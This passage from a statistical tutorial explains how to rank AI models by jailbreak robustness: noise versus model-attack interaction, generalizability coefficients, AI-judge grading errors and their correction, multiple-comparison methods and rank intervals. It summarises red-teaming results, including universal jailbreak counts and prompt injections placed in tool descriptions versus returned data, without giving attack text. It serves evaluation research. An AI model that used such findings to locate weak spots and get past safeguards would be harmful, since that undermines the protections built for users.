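In these simulations, 99.2% of pairs reversed. When two models are equally robust, each attack is like a coin toss between them. The chance that the same model does better on all 16 attacks is 2 × (1/2)^16, or about 1 in 33,000. The simulated figure is slightly below 100%, perhaps because ties don't count as reversals.

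Rankings of real models reverse less often than rankings of simulated ones because real models differ in overall robustness, and a very weak model will lose to a very strong one on every attack. Bhatti and Vaddina slightly overstate the case when they say that rank inversion "is what sampling noise looks like", because their simulation assumes that all models are equally robust, and the real results clearly contradict that. The simulation still shows that a count of reversals can't establish an interaction, since noise alone can produce a higher count.

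A fairer simulation would let models differ overall but give each model the same advantage or disadvantage on every attack. Suppose all 16 kinds of attack had true success rates of 12% against one model and 18% against another. With 139 attempts of each kind against each model, there would still be about a two-thirds chance of at least one reversal, where a kind of attack succeeds more often against the first model. If the rates were 12% and 32%, a reversal would be very unlikely. The number of reversals therefore depends heavily on how close the models' success rates are and how many attacks the tester tried.

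In the invented test, which has five families and 100 attempts in each, C would beat A in at least one family about 40% of the time even if A's true lead were 6 points in every family. C's better result under role-play is therefore weak evidence of an interaction. The distance between the role-play result and the other four is stronger evidence.

### Comparing results with an additive formula

Bhatti and Vaddina recommend a different simulation, which keeps the overall differences between models and between attacks but removes the interaction:

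1. Fit a formula in which the log-odds of success are the sum of one number for the model and one for the attack.
2. Treat the rates from this formula as the true ones, and draw a random number of successes for each combination of model and attack, using as many attempts as the real test did.
3. Calculate how much of the variation in the simulated rates remains after allowing for models and attacks.
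4. Repeat, then compare the results with the same calculation for the real data.

The formula contains no interaction, so any that appears in the simulated results must be noise. The researchers applied this method to HarmBench and to SORRY-Bench, a test of which harmful requests models refuse.

| Benchmark | Rates compared | Attempts per rate | Apparent interaction in the real results | Apparent interaction from noise alone |
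|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 19 models × 16 attacks | About 139 | 18.5% of the variation | 5.8 to 7.2% |
| SORRY-Bench | 43 models × 44 kinds of harm | 10 | 20.3% of the variation | 16.2 to 17.6% |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench seem to have about the same amount of interaction, but noise accounts for only about a third of it in HarmBench and 84% in SORRY-Bench. The difference is mainly due to the number of attempts behind each rate. At a true rate of 50%, a rate from SORRY-Bench's ten attempts has a standard error of 16 points, compared with 4 points for one from HarmBench's 139. SORRY-Bench probably has some real interaction too, since the observed figure is above the range for noise, but it is between models and kinds of harm rather than between models and attacks.

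HarmBench is therefore the better evidence on jailbreaks, and it shows that models have different weaknesses. It is less clear how much this matters for a ranking. In 14 of the 16 attack groups, another model was safer than the one with the lowest overall rate on HarmBench. Bhatti and Vaddina don't say how often this would happen by chance, and with 19 models, several close rivals could each beat the leader on an attack or two through luck. Companies have also changed how they train and guard models since 2024.

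The same caution applies to individual requests, where disagreement between models is not enough to show that they could cover for each other. For 94.5% of the requests, some models in a set of 44 refused and others did not. Bhatti and Vaddina ran a simulation in which models differed only in overall robustness and requests only in difficulty, and it produced such disagreement on 91.8 to 94.2% of requests. For sets of two, three or five models, the real results showed no more variety than the simulation.

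### The same attack in two places

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* relies heavily on cases where two models swap rank between attacks in the data a tool returns and attacks in the tool's description. Overall, 35 of 78 pairs of models swapped. By type of task, the share was 38.5% for travel, 48.7% for the messaging program Slack, 55.1% for banking and 57.7% for office work. Both placements used the same attack text, so this is not a comparison between attack families.

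The paper doesn't report how many reversals noise would produce. Since the order of two equally robust models would reverse about half the time, noise alone could explain the overall reversal rate of 45%.

The paper's other results largely answer this objection. In one test, much like the additive comparison, the researchers fitted two formulas to 6,830 attempts. The first assumed that placement had the same effect on every model, and the second let the effect differ between models. The second fitted far better, with a test statistic of 1,036, where noise would typically give about 12. The paper's appendix reports a different statistic, 1,351.5, and counts 26 extra terms, but the correct number for 13 models and two placements is 12. The test treats attempts that share a task as independent, which exaggerates the evidence, but even a tenth of 1,036 would be far more than noise could explain.

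Based on the paper's full table of results, the models in 21 of the 35 reversed pairs differ by more than 1.96 standard errors under both placements, in opposite directions. If the models in all 78 pairs were equally robust, we would expect noise to produce fewer than one such reversal. The other 14 reversals could easily be noise between closely matched models.

Gemini-3-Flash is involved in 11 of the 21 clear reversals. Attacks in returned data succeeded against it 8.8% of the time, while attacks in tool descriptions succeeded 74.6% of the time. GPT-4.1 had the opposite weakness, with rates of 54.9% and 6.8%. Excluding Gemini-3-Flash lowers the share of pairs that reverse from 45% to 36%.

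A real weakness should also show up in new tasks. The researchers used results from three kinds of task to predict whether each model would be more vulnerable to attacks in tool descriptions or in returned data on the fourth. They were right 76.9% of the time, with a 95% interval of 59.6 to 92.3%. They then repeated the experiment with four of the models in a simpler setup. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1 had the same weak spots as before, but Llama-3.3-70B went from being more vulnerable to attacks in returned data to being more vulnerable to attacks in tool descriptions. So a model's weak spot can depend on the setup as well as on the model.

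### Evidence that weaknesses agree

The rank correlation of 0.93 between FAR.AI's random and expert variants seems to show that models' weaknesses do agree. The ordinary correlation, which uses the success rates themselves, is 0.95. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert's attacks exploited the same weak points that random search had exposed.

The ten combinations of model and domain come from only two models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are too few to show whether a longer ranking of models would stay the same. A large overall gap between the two models can also produce most of the correlation. If all five of Grok's rates were higher than all five of Gemini's in both sets of attacks, but the order of the domains within each model was unrelated between the sets, the expected rank correlation would still be 0.76. The observed correlation of 0.93 therefore suggests that each model's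 weakest domains are also similar in the two sets, but ten points give only modest support for this.

The correlation also doesn't compare attack families, because both sets draw on the same techniques. Timm and colleagues found that some individual techniques in the expert's variants worked broadly, while the effects of others varied between models and domains, which is the pattern an interaction between model and technique would produce.

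The gap between FAR.AI's two groups of models is better evidence of agreement. None of the 23 core strategies produced a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Using only some of those strategies could have narrowed the gap, but it couldn't have put Grok or Gemini ahead on this measure.

Agreement is harder to assess when researchers have only a few models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined benchmarks for the safety of AI agents. With seven models, the rank correlation between two of the measures was −0.64, which suggested that models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. With 18 models, it was 0.02, but leaving out all the models from one of the eight organisations changed it to between −0.22 and 0.39, depending on the organisation.

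*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked twelve models on four benchmarks and found no agreement among the rankings. Kendall's W, which measures agreement, was 0.10. It is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on two of the benchmarks and the safest on another.

The limited agreement between benchmarks is less convincing evidence that models have different weaknesses than it appears. Three of the four benchmarks used only 50 tests per model, which gives standard errors of up to 7 percentage points, and noise that large would reduce agreement even if the models' true rankings matched. The benchmarks also measure different kinds of unsafe behaviour, so the rankings may well agree more when the requests stay the same and only the attack changes.

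### The generalizability coefficient

Generalizability theory combines these sources of variation into one measure of how well a ranking would hold up. Psychologists developed it to estimate how much a person's test score would change under other conditions the tester considers equally acceptable. For a jailbreak ranking, those conditions are a different set of attack families and requests.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on the method, distinguishes absolute error, which includes everything that could change a score, from relative error, which includes only what could change the models' order. A tester who happens to choose strong attack families raises the attack success rate against every model, which adds only to the absolute error. Interaction between models and attack families adds to both errors.

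The generalizability coefficient, G, uses the relative error:

G = model variance / (model variance + relative error variance)

The model variance measures how much the models' true overall rates differ. For K families with n requests each, the relative error variance is (interaction variance)/K + (request variance)/(Kn). This is the formula used earlier for the difference between two models, but with the variances for one model. G ranges from 0, when error accounts for all the differences between scores, to 1, when there is no error. G is also roughly the expected correlation between the scores from two tests that each draw their own families and requests.

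The overall rates of the six models in the invented test have a variance of about 104 squared points, some of which is error. If A and C's interaction is typical, each model has an interaction variance of 41 and a request variance of about 1,207. With five families and 100 requests in each, the relative error variance is 41/5 + 1,207/500, or about 10.6. Subtracting this from 104 leaves a model variance of about 93, so G is 93/104, or about 0.90.

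A tester can also use these variances to predict G for other numbers of families. The table shows these predictions for all six models and for the five other than F, whose 40% success rate is far above the rest.

| Families, with 100 requests each | G for all six models | G without F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

Five attack families seem to be enough to compare all six models, since another five would probably give similar scores. But much of this consistency comes from F, which would come last on almost any test. Removing F reduces the variance between models from 93 to 15, while the error in the other models' scores stays the same. That error is then large compared with the differences between the remaining models.

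A high coefficient therefore doesn't guarantee that the top models are ranked correctly. Whatever the value of G, the standard error of the difference between two models is 4.6 points. Model A leads B by only 2 points and C by 6, so a different five families could easily put either of them first. Readers can rely on this ranking to avoid the worst model, but not to choose the best one.

G is an estimate, and often a poor one. The interaction variance here comes from five differences between one pair of models. The 95% interval for the standard deviation of those differences ran from about 6 to 30 points, so G for five families could be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.96. Using the results by family for all six models would give a better estimate of the interaction.

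The estimate of the model variance would still be uncertain, because it depends on only six models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which applies generalizability theory to benchmarks that use AI judges, has the same problem. It estimates the error variance from tens of thousands of independent pieces of information, but the number available for estimating the variance between systems is only one less than the number of systems.

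### Coefficients for real safety tests

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) calculated the coefficient for a set of safety benchmarks. The study tested six leading models for bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It ran each test on the models directly and through three kinds of scaffold, the software built around a model to make it an agent. One model had no valid sycophancy results, so the main calculation uses the other five.

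G was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The estimated standard deviation was about 2.6 points for the models' true average scores and about 4.5 points for the relative error. The largest source of error was the interaction between models and benchmarks. Gringras projects that a larger study with 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds would have a G of 0.51.

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites Gringras's study as finding "near-zero" generalizability. The October 2026 version of the study doesn't support that description. It gives a coefficient of 0.00 only for the data before exclusions, and 0.58 when sycophancy is left out. With so few models, the interval covers almost everything from a useless ranking to a very good one. Gringras reasonably concludes that the data don't justify basing release decisions on one combined safety score, but the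 data also don't show that such a score is worthless.

The study is also only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. Bias and sycophancy are different kinds of behaviour, so a model could easily do well on one and badly on the other. Attack families are all meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, and the same safeguards may stop several of them. G could therefore be higher for a jailbreak test with the same number of families, but checking this would require results for many models on many families.

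Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that some parts of a ranking hold up better than others. They ranked 13 open models using different combinations of the prompts and scoring methods from five harm benchmarks. One model stayed among the three safest in every combination they compared, and two models whose refusals had been deliberately removed stayed among the four least safe. The models in between moved much more, and one fine-tuned for finance ranged across nine places. Part of this movement came from the scoring methods rather than the prompts. The models in the middle were also the most closely matched. In the invented test, the most closely matched models are A, B, C and D at the top, which are all within 7 points of one another.

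## How grading errors change the order

The order in the middle of Khan and Hadfield-Menell's ranking changed partly because different judges graded the same responses differently. A judge can miss a harmful response or count a harmless one as a successful attack, and testing more requests or attack families doesn't correct either mistake. How much these mistakes distort a ranking depends mostly on whether the judge makes them equally often for every model.

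### From true rates to measured rates

Let a be a model's true success rate, the share of attempts that really succeed. The judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of true successes that it catches. Its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. Out of 1,000 attempts, 1,000a succeed, and the judge counts a fraction TPR of them. The other 1,000(1 − a) fail, and the judge counts a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two and dividing by 1,000 gives

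expected measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

If a judge has the same TPR and FPR for two models, the expected gap between their measured rates is the true gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR). A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% would, on average, shrink a true gap of 10 points to 8.5 but keep the models in the right order.

The order can be wrong when the judge's error rates differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that grades 80% of each model's responses correctly. The expected measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% for the first model, and 90% and 30% for the second. The judge misses fewer of the second model's harmful responses but wrongly flags more of its harmless ones, so its accuracy is the same for both. Accuracy alone therefore can't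 show that a judge has the same error rates for two models.

More attempts make this problem worse. The false gap of 14 points is about 4.5 standard errors with 500 attempts per model and about 45 with 50,000.

For robust models, false positives matter most because nearly all attempts fail. Suppose models A and C from the invented test both have a true success rate of 10%, and the judge correctly counts 90% of the successful attempts against each. If it also wrongly counts 3.3% of the failed attempts against A and 10% of those against C as successes, the expected measured rates are 12% and 18%, and A's lead is entirely due to the judge's errors.

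False positives also build up when a tester counts a request as jailbroken if any of several attempts succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with 50 attempts per request, a judge with an FPR of 1% would count 39.5% of requests as jailbroken even if every attempt failed. With an FPR of 3%, the figure would be 78%. Two perfectly robust models could therefore end up almost 40 points apart if they were graded at these two rates. The calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, but the judge may repeat the same mistake on similar responses, which would lower both figures.

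There is evidence that judges err more on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely, which two judges often mistook for harmful compliance. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with human labels on responses from four open models. The researchers used equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each combination of model and attack. On average the judges did only slightly better than a coin toss, and their accuracy varied with both the model and the attack. But people had labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, rating 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless. This left out the many obvious refusals, so the judges would probably be much more accurate on all the responses from an ordinary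 test.

### Correcting the measured rate

A tester who knows a judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate. If p is the measured rate,

a = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. The tester has people label a sample of responses, then compares the judge's verdicts with those labels to estimate TPR and FPR.

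The estimates of TPR and FPR have sampling errors of their own. If people label m₁ true successes and m₀ failures, and the test has n attempts, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Suppose people label 40 successes and 100 failures for model A, and find that the judge caught 36 of the successes and wrongly counted 5 of the failures. A's measured rate of 12% becomes (0.12 − 0.05)/0.85, or 8.2%. Its standard error rises from 1.5 to 2.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 14.0%. Even with unlimited attempts, the standard error would be 2.4 points, because the labelled sample would be no larger. (Lee and colleagues also adjust the interval slightly for small samples.)

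Nearly all of that remaining uncertainty comes from the FPR. Lee and colleagues recommend first labelling a small pilot sample, then using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels between successes and failures. For a robust model like A, most of those labels should go to failures.

To compare two models, the tester must also decide whether to assume that the judge has the same error rates for both. The next table uses the same estimated rates for A and C. Like the original comparison, it treats the attempts as independent.

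| Correction | C minus A | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 points | 1.6 to 10.4 points |
| One labelled sample for both models | 7.1 points | 1.8 to 12.3 points |
| A separate labelled sample for each model | 7.1 points | −1.3 to 15.4 points |

C is significantly worse only if the tester assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both models. Checking that assumption requires a separate sample of labels for each model, and with 140 labels per model, the interval for the difference between the models includes zero.

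If the assumption is false, it can make the comparison less accurate. In the example with two true rates of 50%, averaging the judge's error rates gives a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23%. Using these averages for both models would widen the false gap from 14 points to 23.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar failure with real models. On biology exam questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3. Correcting each model separately gave a difference near zero, but the interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead for Gemma 3.

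The judge graded Gemma's answers very poorly, with a TPR − FPR of only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Both corrections divide by this quantity, so a small value greatly magnifies any error. Fiedler also tried a method that starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them. It put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, but its interval missed the true value.

Corrections also fail if the labelled responses are unlike the rest. For example, error rates measured on responses to plain requests may not hold for responses to jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues found that AI judges tended to classify safe responses as unsafe. Three of their eight models produced unsafe responses less often with jailbreaks than without them, and the researchers list the judge's behaviour among the possible explanations.

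### Changing the judge

Most publishers have too few human labels to correct their rankings, but they can check whether the order changes under another judge. This check can't show which judge is right, because two judges may disagree about what counts as harmful without either making a mistake.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell tried all 25 combinations of prompts and scorers from their five benchmarks. They generated one response per model and prompt and gave the same responses to every scorer, so random variation in the responses couldn't explain differences between scorers. When they changed the scorer and kept the prompts, the median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points. When they changed the prompts and kept the scorer, it was 9.9 points. The scorer mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models, and the researchers call the comparison suggestive.

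Much of this variation comes from how strict the scorers are. One counted almost any answer as unsafe and gave an average unsafe rate of 97% on its own benchmark's prompts. The other four gave rates of about 12 to 45% for the same responses. A strict scorer can raise every model's rate without changing the order, so the standard deviations are weak evidence about the ranking, and the ranks themselves are better evidence. Even without the strictest scorer, models in the middle moved by up to 9 places, while those at the top and bottom barely moved.

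Even the wording of a judge's instructions can change a model's measured harmful-response rate. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave one judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 12 differently worded sets of instructions with the same definition of harm. The judge graded six models' responses to 400 requests from HarmBench. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the instructions, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%.

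Zhang measured the effect on the ranking with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of models at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones. Six models make 15 pairs, so reversing one pair gives a tau of (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87. The average tau between Zhang's rankings was 0.89, with a 95% interval of 0.80 to 0.96. Two sets of instructions therefore disagreed on the order of about one pair of models on average.

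Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the ranking. GLM-5 had a higher harmful-response rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under all six sets of instructions that told the judge to assess each claim separately. Under the six that asked for one overall verdict, GLM-5's rate was higher three times, Sonnet's twice, and they tied once. DeepSeek V3 was always the least safe. MiniMax M2 had the lowest rate, or tied for it, under every set of instructions. Zhang also describes its place as the safest model as stable, but this is less certain because in about half of the simulated resamples of the requests, its order with GPT-4.1 depended on the instructions.

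When the judge model varied as well, the average tau fell to 0.74, equivalent to about two swapped pairs. Zhang had no human labels, so couldn't determine which instructions were most accurate. Results for copyright requests were far more sensitive to the judge's instructions than any others. Their harmful-response rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with 4.3 for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime. A ranking based on weapons and cyberattacks may therefore depend less on the judge's instructions than Zhang's overall figures suggest.

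Nguyen and colleagues compared three grading methods, and the results differed much more. Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under one method and last under another, but when the results were averaged over all eight, the order of the models stayed the same.

| Grading method | Llama 2 | Qwen3 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 44.8% | 73.5% | 86.8% |
| Trained classifier | 14.8% | 17.8% | 27.5% |
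| Language model with written criteria | 10.0% | 23.3% | 47.3% |

A judge that misreads translated answers tends to misread them for every model. Such an error can greatly change an attack's measured strength but has much less effect on the order of the models.

Averaging over attacks gives less protection against grading errors when there are only one or two attacks. For one attack, in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, the classifier gave Llama 2 the highest success rate of the three models, at 60%, while the language-model judge gave it the lowest, at 8%. Averaging over eight attacks hid this disagreement, but a tester who used only that attack could have ranked Llama 2 first or last, depending on the grading method. Each model was tested on only 50 requests, and the two methods may not have graded the same responses, but a 52-point difference is hard to attribute to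 chance.

### How FAR.AI checked its judge

Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely report a judge's accuracy separately for each model. Timm and colleagues did so for four models, using 600 responses labelled by FAR.AI's red team.

| Model | True successes missed | Failures wrongly counted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21 of 85 (24.7%) | 4 of 87 (4.6%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 37 of 161 (23.0%) | 2 of 67 (3.0%) |
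| GPT-5.5 | No true successes in the sample | 2 of 100 (2.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No true successes in the sample | 0 of 100 (0%) |

Timm and colleagues conclude that the judge's errors don't affect comparisons between models. The table supports this for Gemini and Grok 4.3, which have similar error rates, but it can't for Claude or GPT, because a miss rate can be calculated only from true successes. Gemini is the only one of the leaderboard's four main models in the table. FAR.AI published no error rates for the other three, Grok 4.5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

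The first labellers found five successful jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, all of which the judge had missed. FAR.AI then had reviewers relabel every response on which the judge and the first labeller disagreed, without showing them either verdict. The reviewers labelled all five as failures, so the judge's miss rate for GPT-5.5 went from 100% to unknown. Across all four models, relabelling lowered the miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. Because the reviewers saw only disagreements, they could rule out apparent errors by the judge but couldn't find errors that the first labeller had also made.

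The judge missed 24.7% of the real successes in Gemini's sample, but it may have missed a larger share across all of Gemini's responses. For Gemini and Grok 4.3, FAR.AI sampled roughly equal numbers of responses that the judge had counted as successes and responses that it had rejected. In Gemini's sample, 64 of the 68 responses counted as successes were real successes, as were 21 of the 104 rejected responses. If the judge had counted 20% of all Gemini's responses as successes, and these proportions held, the true success rate would be about 35% and the judge would have missed nearly half of the successes.

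When the judge misses successful attacks, it can greatly lower the count of universal jailbreaks, which must succeed on at least 75% of a domain's requests. At the error rates in the table, a variant would have to work on almost every request against Gemini to have an expected score of 75%. But 231 of the expert's 500 variants passed, so the judge probably misses fewer successes when a strong jailbreak produces a detailed answer. Gemini's true count could still be well above 231.

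The judge's errors might have hidden a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If the judge missed 40% of the successes against one of them, a variant that worked every time would score about 60% and not count as universal. FAR.AI's results don't rule this out, but the human labels give some independent evidence that Claude models are robust. People found no successes among 100 randomly chosen responses from Claude Opus 4.7, which puts the true success rate of attacks on it in those early runs below about 4%. But that is an older model, and 100 responses are too few to rule out a rare variant that works reliably. FAR.AI could check the counts of zero for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol more directly by having people label the responses from these models that came closest to passing.

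## Comparing many models and putting intervals on ranks

A ranking of m models contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The four main models on FAR.AI's leaderboard make six pairs, the six models in the invented test (A to F) make 15, and the 54 models in Gray Swan's misuse benchmarks make 1,431.

A test at the 5% level wrongly finds a difference between two equally robust models 5% of the time. If all six models were equally robust, a tester who checked all 15 pairs this way would find at least one false difference about 37% of the time. (The chance would be 54% if the 15 tests were independent, but they overlap because each model appears in five of them.) With 54 equally robust models, the tester would expect about 72 false differences.

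### Correcting for many comparisons

The family-wise error rate is the probability of making at least one false claim in a set of comparisons. "Family" here means that set, not a family of attacks. Bonferroni's method keeps this rate at or below 5% by testing each of k comparisons at the 5%/k level. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is at most k × 5%/k, or 5%. The method therefore works whether or not the comparisons are independent.

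For 15 pairs, Bonferroni's correction lowers the significance level from 5% to 0.33%, so a difference must be at least 2.94 standard errors instead of 1.96 to be significant. A and C are 6 points apart, or 2.67 standard errors, which is significant if the tester compares only these two models but not after the correction for all 15 pairs.

The threshold rises slowly as more models are ranked. For 54 models, which form 1,431 pairs, it is 4.14 standard errors. If each model had 1,000 independent attempts and a success rate near 5%, two models would have to differ by about 4.0 percentage points, compared with 1.9 without correction.

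Tukey's method is designed to compare every pair in a group. It uses the distribution of the largest difference, in standard errors, that chance would produce among equal models. For six models the threshold is 2.85, slightly below Bonferroni's because Tukey's method accounts for the overlap between comparisons.

With Holm's method, the tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. This limits the family-wise error rate just as Bonferroni's method does, and never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni's. The p-value for A and C, 0.0077, is the tenth smallest, so the tester compares it with 0.05/6, or 0.0083, and it just passes.

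The false discovery rate, a looser standard, is the average share of false claims among the differences a tester reports. Testers usually control it with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which compares the i-th smallest of k p-values with a threshold of 0.05 × i/k. They find the largest p-value at or below its threshold, then report that difference and every difference with a smaller p-value.

| Method | What it limits to 5% | Significant pairs out of 15 |
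|---|---|---|
| No correction | Chance of a false difference in each pair | 12 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | Average share of false differences among those reported | 12 |
| Holm | Chance of any false difference | 10 |
| Tukey | Chance of any false difference | 8 |
| Bonferroni | Chance of any false difference | 8 |

An uncorrected test is appropriate for a claim about one pair of models chosen before seeing the results. Controlling the false discovery rate is appropriate for a list of differences to investigate further, where a few mistakes do little harm. A claim about the whole ranking requires controlling the family-wise error rate, because a single wrong pair makes the ranking wrong.

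These counts were calculated as if all attempts were independent. If the tester compared A and C attempt by attempt, and 40 attempts had succeeded against both, the gap would be 3.6 standard errors and would remain significant even after Bonferroni's correction. Pairing the results can therefore matter more than choosing a better correction.

### League tables of schools and clinics

Statisticians faced the same problem in the 1990s, when British newspapers began turning official data on schools and hospitals into league tables. *League tables and their limitations* (Goldstein and Spiegelhalter, 1996) showed how to put an interval around a rank by simulation. A computer draws a plausible true value for each institution, based on its estimate and standard error, and ranks the draws. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of an institution's simulated ranks form its interval.

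They tried this on teenage conception rates in Scotland's health board areas. They could conclude firmly only that one board was in the lower quarter, two more were in the lower half, and four were in the top half. When they compared exam results at 75 schools and colleges, adjusted for students' earlier grades, they could not tell apart about two thirds of the pairs. They recommended using rankings to pick out institutions at the extremes for further study, not as final judgements.

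Marshall and Spiegelhalter (1998), in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, applied the simulation to 52 British fertility clinics with 25,730 treatments in total. Bourne Hall, a large clinic with 1,315 treatments, ranked 25th from the bottom, with a 95% interval from 15th to 36th. Newham General, with only 68 treatments, also ranked near the middle, but its interval ran from third from the bottom to third from the top. Southmead General, with 82 treatments, ranked sixth from the top, but the researchers could not confidently place it even in the top half.

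Eighteen of the 52 clinics had success rates whose confidence intervals excluded the national average, yet only one clinic could be confidently placed in the bottom quarter and only five in the top quarter. A group can contain large, well-established differences and still have a very uncertain order when many of its members have similar scores near the middle.

Marshall and Spiegelhalter also compared two successive years. One clinic fell 22 places when its success rate dropped by 4.2 percentage points, a change that was not statistically significant. Only two of the clinics that moved 23 places or fewer had a significant change in their success rate. Similarly, a drop of a few places on an AI leaderboard may not mean that an update made the model worse.

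### Why simulated ranks fail near ties

The simulation gives misleading intervals when models are equal or nearly equal, as the leading ones in a ranking may well be. Suppose that ten models have the same true success rate. One of them will do best in the test through luck, typically with a measured rate about 1.5 standard errors better than its true one. The simulation starts from the measured rates, so this model has the same lucky advantage in every repetition. Its simulated ranks cluster near first place and the unluckiest model's cluster near tenth, although the two are equally good.

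Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet (2018), in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions*, measured how often intervals on ranks fail. They studied a simulation method that was supposed to give simultaneous intervals, meaning that all the intervals would be correct together 90% of the time. In their hardest test, the institutions' true values differed only slightly, with a standard deviation half the size of each estimate's standard error.

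| Institutions | Simulated ranks: all intervals correct | Tukey's method: all intervals correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.8% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 2.7% | 100.0% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 99.7% |

The simulated method did better when the true values were further apart, but a tester doesn't know in advance how far apart they are. Tukey's method was right more often than the intended 90%, so its intervals were wider than necessary.

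Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the original data and ranks the results, has the same problem. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, proved that when there are more than two items to rank, bootstrapped intervals for even a single rank can miss the true rank more often than they should. When many items are tied, the chance that such an interval contains the true rank approaches zero as the number of tied items grows.

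### Building a rank interval from differences

Mogstad and colleagues avoid the problem by working with differences between scores instead of simulated ranks. A model's true rank depends only on which other models are truly better and which are truly worse. The tester first calculates confidence intervals for the differences, wide enough that all of them are correct together 95% of the time. For each of m models, the tester then counts the significant differences:

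lowest possible rank number = 1 + number of models significantly better

highest possible rank number = m − number of models significantly worse

If all the intervals for the differences are correct, every model that the tester counted as better or worse really is, so the true rank must lie between the two limits. The method still works when models are nearly tied, because it doesn't order two models unless the data separate them.

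Mogstad and colleagues illustrate this with five areas of the United States, ranked by a measure of how well children from poorer families do later in life. Trenton came third with a score of 0.433. Linton was significantly better, Albany was significantly worse, and the other two areas did not differ significantly from Trenton. The interval for Trenton's rank is therefore 2 to 4.

Albany had the lowest score, with a standard error of only 0.002, but its rank interval runs from 4 to 5. Fourth-placed Jordan had a standard error of 0.050, so Jordan's true score could have been below Albany's. On an AI leaderboard, a new model with few attempts could also widen the rank intervals of well-tested models.

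The method can give wide intervals even for large surveys. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, applied it to the 2018 PISA maths scores of 37 countries. The United Kingdom came 13th, with an interval from 7th to 23rd, and 12 countries could have belonged to the top five. Colombia, however, came last with an interval that contained only 37th place. Mogstad and colleagues found that a ranking of the 50 most populous American areas was fairly precise, but rankings of all areas, or of smaller neighbourhoods, were much less informative.

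With the Bonferroni threshold of 2.94 standard errors, eight pairs among models A to F still differ significantly. A is significantly better than D, E and F, so its rank is at worst 6 − 3 = 3. Only A is significantly better than D, and only F is significantly worse, so D's interval is 2 to 5. The last column of the table gives the intervals for all six models.

| Model | Attack success rate | Rank interval without correction | Rank interval for one model chosen in advance | Simultaneous rank intervals |
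|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| B | 14% | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| C | 18% | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 1 to 5 |
| D | 19% | 3 to 4 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| E | 25% | 5 | 4 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| F | 40% | 6 | 6 | 6 |

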